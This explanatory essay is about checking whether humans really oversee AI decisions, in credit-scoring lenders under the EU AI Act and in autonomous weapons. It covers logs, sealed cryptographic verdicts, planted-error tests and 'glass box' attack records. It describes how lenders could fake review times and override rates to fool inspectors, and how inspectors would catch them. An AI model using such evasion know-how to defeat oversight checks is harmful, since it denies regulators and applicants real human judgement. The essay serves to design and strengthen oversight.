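The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to Kainan and Hershman, this requirement and Article 14's human oversight requirement now apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of systems that includes credit scoring. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if an inspector arrives a year after a decision.

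Logs also show how often officers override the software, but a lender can set that rate by telling its officers to reject 3% of proposals. An inspector could expose officers who fill this quota at random by rechecking a sample of the rejected files. To evade this check, a lender might have its software add a few absurd proposals every day for the officers to catch, and the inspector would then have to trace where the errors came from.

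The time an officer spends on each file is stronger evidence because it limits how much she can have read. But the lender can fake this too, for example by disabling the "approve" button for three minutes while officers do other work. The recorded times would then bunch just above three minutes, unless the lender made the delay random. Comparing easy files with difficult ones is more informative. Officers who read the files should usually take longer over a self-employed applicant with four bank accounts than over a teacher with one, and a random delay would not produce that pattern.

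### Sealing a verdict before the proposal appears

A lender that wants to prove what its officer thought before she saw the AI's proposal can use a cryptographic commitment. This works like a sealed envelope that the officer hands to the inspector and opens later. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice recover the data from the code or find two pieces of data with the same code.

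In the nurse's case, the procedure would be:

1. The officer reads the file without the proposal and enters "grant".
2. Her computer generates a long random number and calculates c = H(file number, verdict, random number), where H is the hash function.
3. It sends c to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together.
4. The software shows its proposal, and the officer makes her final decision.
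5. Months later, the inspector asks for the verdict and the random number, recalculates the hash and compares it with c.

If the lender has changed "grant" to "refuse" in the meantime, the hashes will not match. The random number is necessary because there are only two possible verdicts. Without it, anyone who knew the file number could calculate the hash for both and see which one matches. The timestamp has to come from outside the lender, which could set its own clock back.

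A timestamp proves that the sealed verdict existed by a certain time, but not that the officer had yet to see the proposal. To prove that, somebody outside the lender, such as the software's vendor, would have to withhold the proposal until the verdict arrived. Even then, the lender might have run a second copy of the software beforehand and shown the officer the result.

The lender could also seal both "grant" and "refuse" for the same file and later open whichever looks better. The inspector should therefore accept exactly one commitment per file number and count a missing commitment as a failure. Kainan and Hershman apply a similar rule to their logs, where a change does not go ahead if its record is missing.

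No commitment can show that a person thought about the case. The hash and the timestamp would still be valid if the officer had tossed a coin, if a script had entered the verdict for her, or if she had photographed the file with her phone, asked another AI and typed in its answer.

Shared mistakes can reveal some of this copying. If the software is wrong about 20 of 400 files and the officer's sealed verdicts contain the same 20 mistakes, she probably copied them from that software or something very like it. If she uses a better AI, her verdicts will contain few of these mistakes. Applicants will benefit, but a lender that promised them a human judgement will not have provided one.

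### Interviews and the inspector's own errors

An interview can reveal things that no log contains, such as a manager's threat to an officer who rejected too much. It works best in person, soon after the decision, on a file that the inspector picks, and without the manager in the room. On a video call, an officer may read out an AI's answers. Even in person, she may remember her reasons wrongly, or describe the check she usually makes instead of the one she made that day. Officer C is hard for any interviewer to assess because he can explain every file he opens.

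An inspector gets the strongest evidence by planting errors. The result depends on what officers do with a wrong proposal, so polished records and rehearsed answers don't help them. This method also needs the most cooperation, because the inspector has to change the software's proposals before they reach the officer's screen.

Somebody at the lender will probably know a test is under way, and could warn the officers or send suspicious files to the best ones. The inspector can look for signs of this in the logs. If officers spend six minutes on files with planted errors and 40 seconds on comparable real files, they have probably recognised the test. Picking the files and officers at random, over months instead of one announced week, makes cheating harder. The inspector still can't tell from planted errors whether an officer finds mistakes herself or has a good AI on her phone, and has to watch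 her work if that difference matters.

### Weapons that look the same from outside

Arms inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements, but there is no comparable measurement for AI systems. For the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, experts built equipment that told types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

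A drone that waits for a human command can have the same airframe, camera, computer and missiles as one that attacks by itself. The only difference may be one software setting. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and are unlikely to give them up. Inspectors could read the software instead, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive, and they could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

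Without a government's cooperation, investigators have to look for clues on the battlefield. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests several:

- Weapons that react faster than a person could may be operating autonomously.
- A swarm of hundreds of drones that adapts to events probably has no human operator for each drone. (Drones that only follow a programmed GPS route can look similar.)
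- If a recovered drone has no way to receive commands, it probably operated autonomously. If it lacks the specialised chips that AI software needs, it probably did not.

Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, so wreckage often won't show whether a human controlled an attack. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

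### Sealed records of each attack

Nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon will wait for a human, so *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking afterwards whether a human ordered a particular attack. The scheme, developed within ICRAC, resembles the sealed verdict.

The control console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the commander, who might carry them on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, calculates a hash of the recording around the moment of the command and stores it with the time. The console sends the hash to a similar box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. If the weapon fired before the command, the command cannot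 have caused the shot.

The government keeps the recordings. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect only the codes, which would be useless to an enemy who stole them. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation can request the recording and check it against the code.

Under Altmann's more detailed 2024 proposal, the organisation would wait some months before asking for a recording, so that the recording no longer had military value. A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks would first send its data to the control station. The organisation would select attacks at random or investigate them when someone raised doubts. Random selection seems important because governments may hesitate to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

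Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, because someone else may have used the operator's key. A hash also cannot show that the recording was genuine when the box sealed it, although a government would need to have a fake video ready at the moment of the attack. A weapon that the government never registered would have no glass box. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they therefore combine the scheme with routine inspections of military sites and governments' own intelligence. Altmann says that possible ways of cheating still need systematic study and that the equipment needs development and testing.

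If an operator spends 20 seconds on each target and accepts whatever the software proposes, the record will still contain a real person, a real command and the right time. The video would show an investigator what was on the screen and for how long, so the investigator could judge whether anyone could have recognised a bus. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Even with better equipment, the recording could show that this information was available, but not that the commander used it.

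### What a lender could state in a filing

A lender has fewer secrets than an air force, so it could publish figures about its reviewers every year. Suppose it has hired enough officers for proper checks. Its filing might look like this:

| Line | Sample entry for one year | Could an outside auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that a person reviewed | 100,000 | Yes, against loan records and letters |
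| Reviewers | Six full-time credit officers | Yes, against the payroll |
| Median time per file | 4 minutes 10 seconds, with 6% of files under 30 seconds | Partly. Logs show how long a file was open |
| Catch rate on planted errors | 73% (438 of 600) | Yes, if the auditor chose and placed the errors |
| Sound proposals rejected | 1%, from a rechecked sample | Yes, by rechecking the files |
| Rejections carried out | 4,581 of 4,600 | Yes, by tracing a sample to the applicants |

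The lender should report the share of very short reviews alongside the median review time, because officers could approve 49% of the files in two seconds and the median might not change. The catch rate would be more useful with a separate figure for each type of error. If the lender planted the errors itself, it should say so, since it could have chosen errors that were easy to catch.

Even a reader without access can check whether the figures are consistent. Half of the 100,000 files took at least 4 minutes 10 seconds each, so those files alone took at least 3,470 hours. Six officers who each work seven hours a day for 250 days have 10,500 hours, so the claim is possible. A single officer has only 1,750 hours, so a lender that reported the same median with one officer would be wrong or lying.

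The reader can also estimate how many errors got through. Let W be the number of wrong proposals. If the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the officers rejected 73% of the wrong proposals and 1% of the rest, so 0.73W + 0.01(100,000 − W) = 4,600, which gives W = 5,000. They therefore missed about 1,350 wrong proposals. A lender may be reluctant to publish figures that allow this calculation, but they are much more informative than a promise of "robust human oversight".

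The sample contains no claim that a person made every decision, because no auditor could confirm it. An executive could still sign a narrower statement that the figures are accurate, that the lender has tested its review process, and that it has disclosed any serious weaknesses. For more than 20 years, American executives have had to sign similar statements about their companies' accounts.

### Whether certification changed conduct

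Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify that their company's reports contain no material misstatements. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing errors and fraud, and have told the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully, under a related criminal provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

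It is unclear how much the signatures themselves achieved. *Taking the Oath* concluded that certification changed how investors responded to financial reports, but research by Bruce Haslem and colleagues found no such effect. Haslem's explanation, reported by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, was that investors had already worked out which companies were good or bad. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act and found that differences in method made the conflicting results on certification impossible to reconcile. Share prices are also only indirect evidence of whether executives behaved differently.

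Financial reporting improved after 2002. Companies made less use of accounting adjustments to make profits look better, although some changed business decisions instead, such as how much to spend. The Act applied to all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no similar group of companies outside it for comparison, and Coates and Srinivasan think there is only weak evidence that the Act caused the improvement.

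The evidence is stronger for section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls and larger companies to get an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. The smallest companies were exempt, and the economist Peter Iliev found that companies just above the $75 million threshold reported their profits more cautiously than those just below it. After a similar reporting rule was introduced for American banks in the early 1990s, the money they set aside for bad loans matched their later losses more closely. These findings give the lender a reason to rely more on an auditor's test than on a director's signature.

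Section 404 has not worked well as an early warning. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a study of 659 companies that had to correct their published accounts between 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported serious control weaknesses beforehand, and 314 of the other 525 acknowledged weaknesses once they were correcting their accounts. Rice and Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) had already found that only a minority of such companies reported their weaknesses beforehand, and that the share was falling.

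Companies also seem to have been punished for honesty. Those that had given a warning were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action after correcting their accounts, and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top executive. The researchers suggest that a company cannot easily claim ignorance after admitting a weakness. A regulator of AI-assisted decisions could create the same incentive to hide weaknesses if it fined lenders that report a catch rate of 40% but never tested those that report 90%. It would do better to plant its own errors at some lenders each year and punish false figures more severely than low ones.

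Companies may also design controls that are easy to audit rather than effective. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that the Act may have had this effect. Similarly, an officer at the lender could keep every file open for exactly as long as the auditor expects without reviewing it properly.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed exempting most public companies from the auditor's opinion on their controls (Cooley, 2026). The proposal would raise the threshold from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly traded shares and exempt about 1,700 more companies, according to Umesh (2026). Some evidence supports sparing small companies, since Iliev found that their share prices rose when the regulator postponed their section 404 deadline. Small lenders could have a similar complaint about planted errors, because an auditor needs roughly as many planted errors to measure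 a catch rate at a lender that makes 5,000 decisions a year as at one that makes 100,000.
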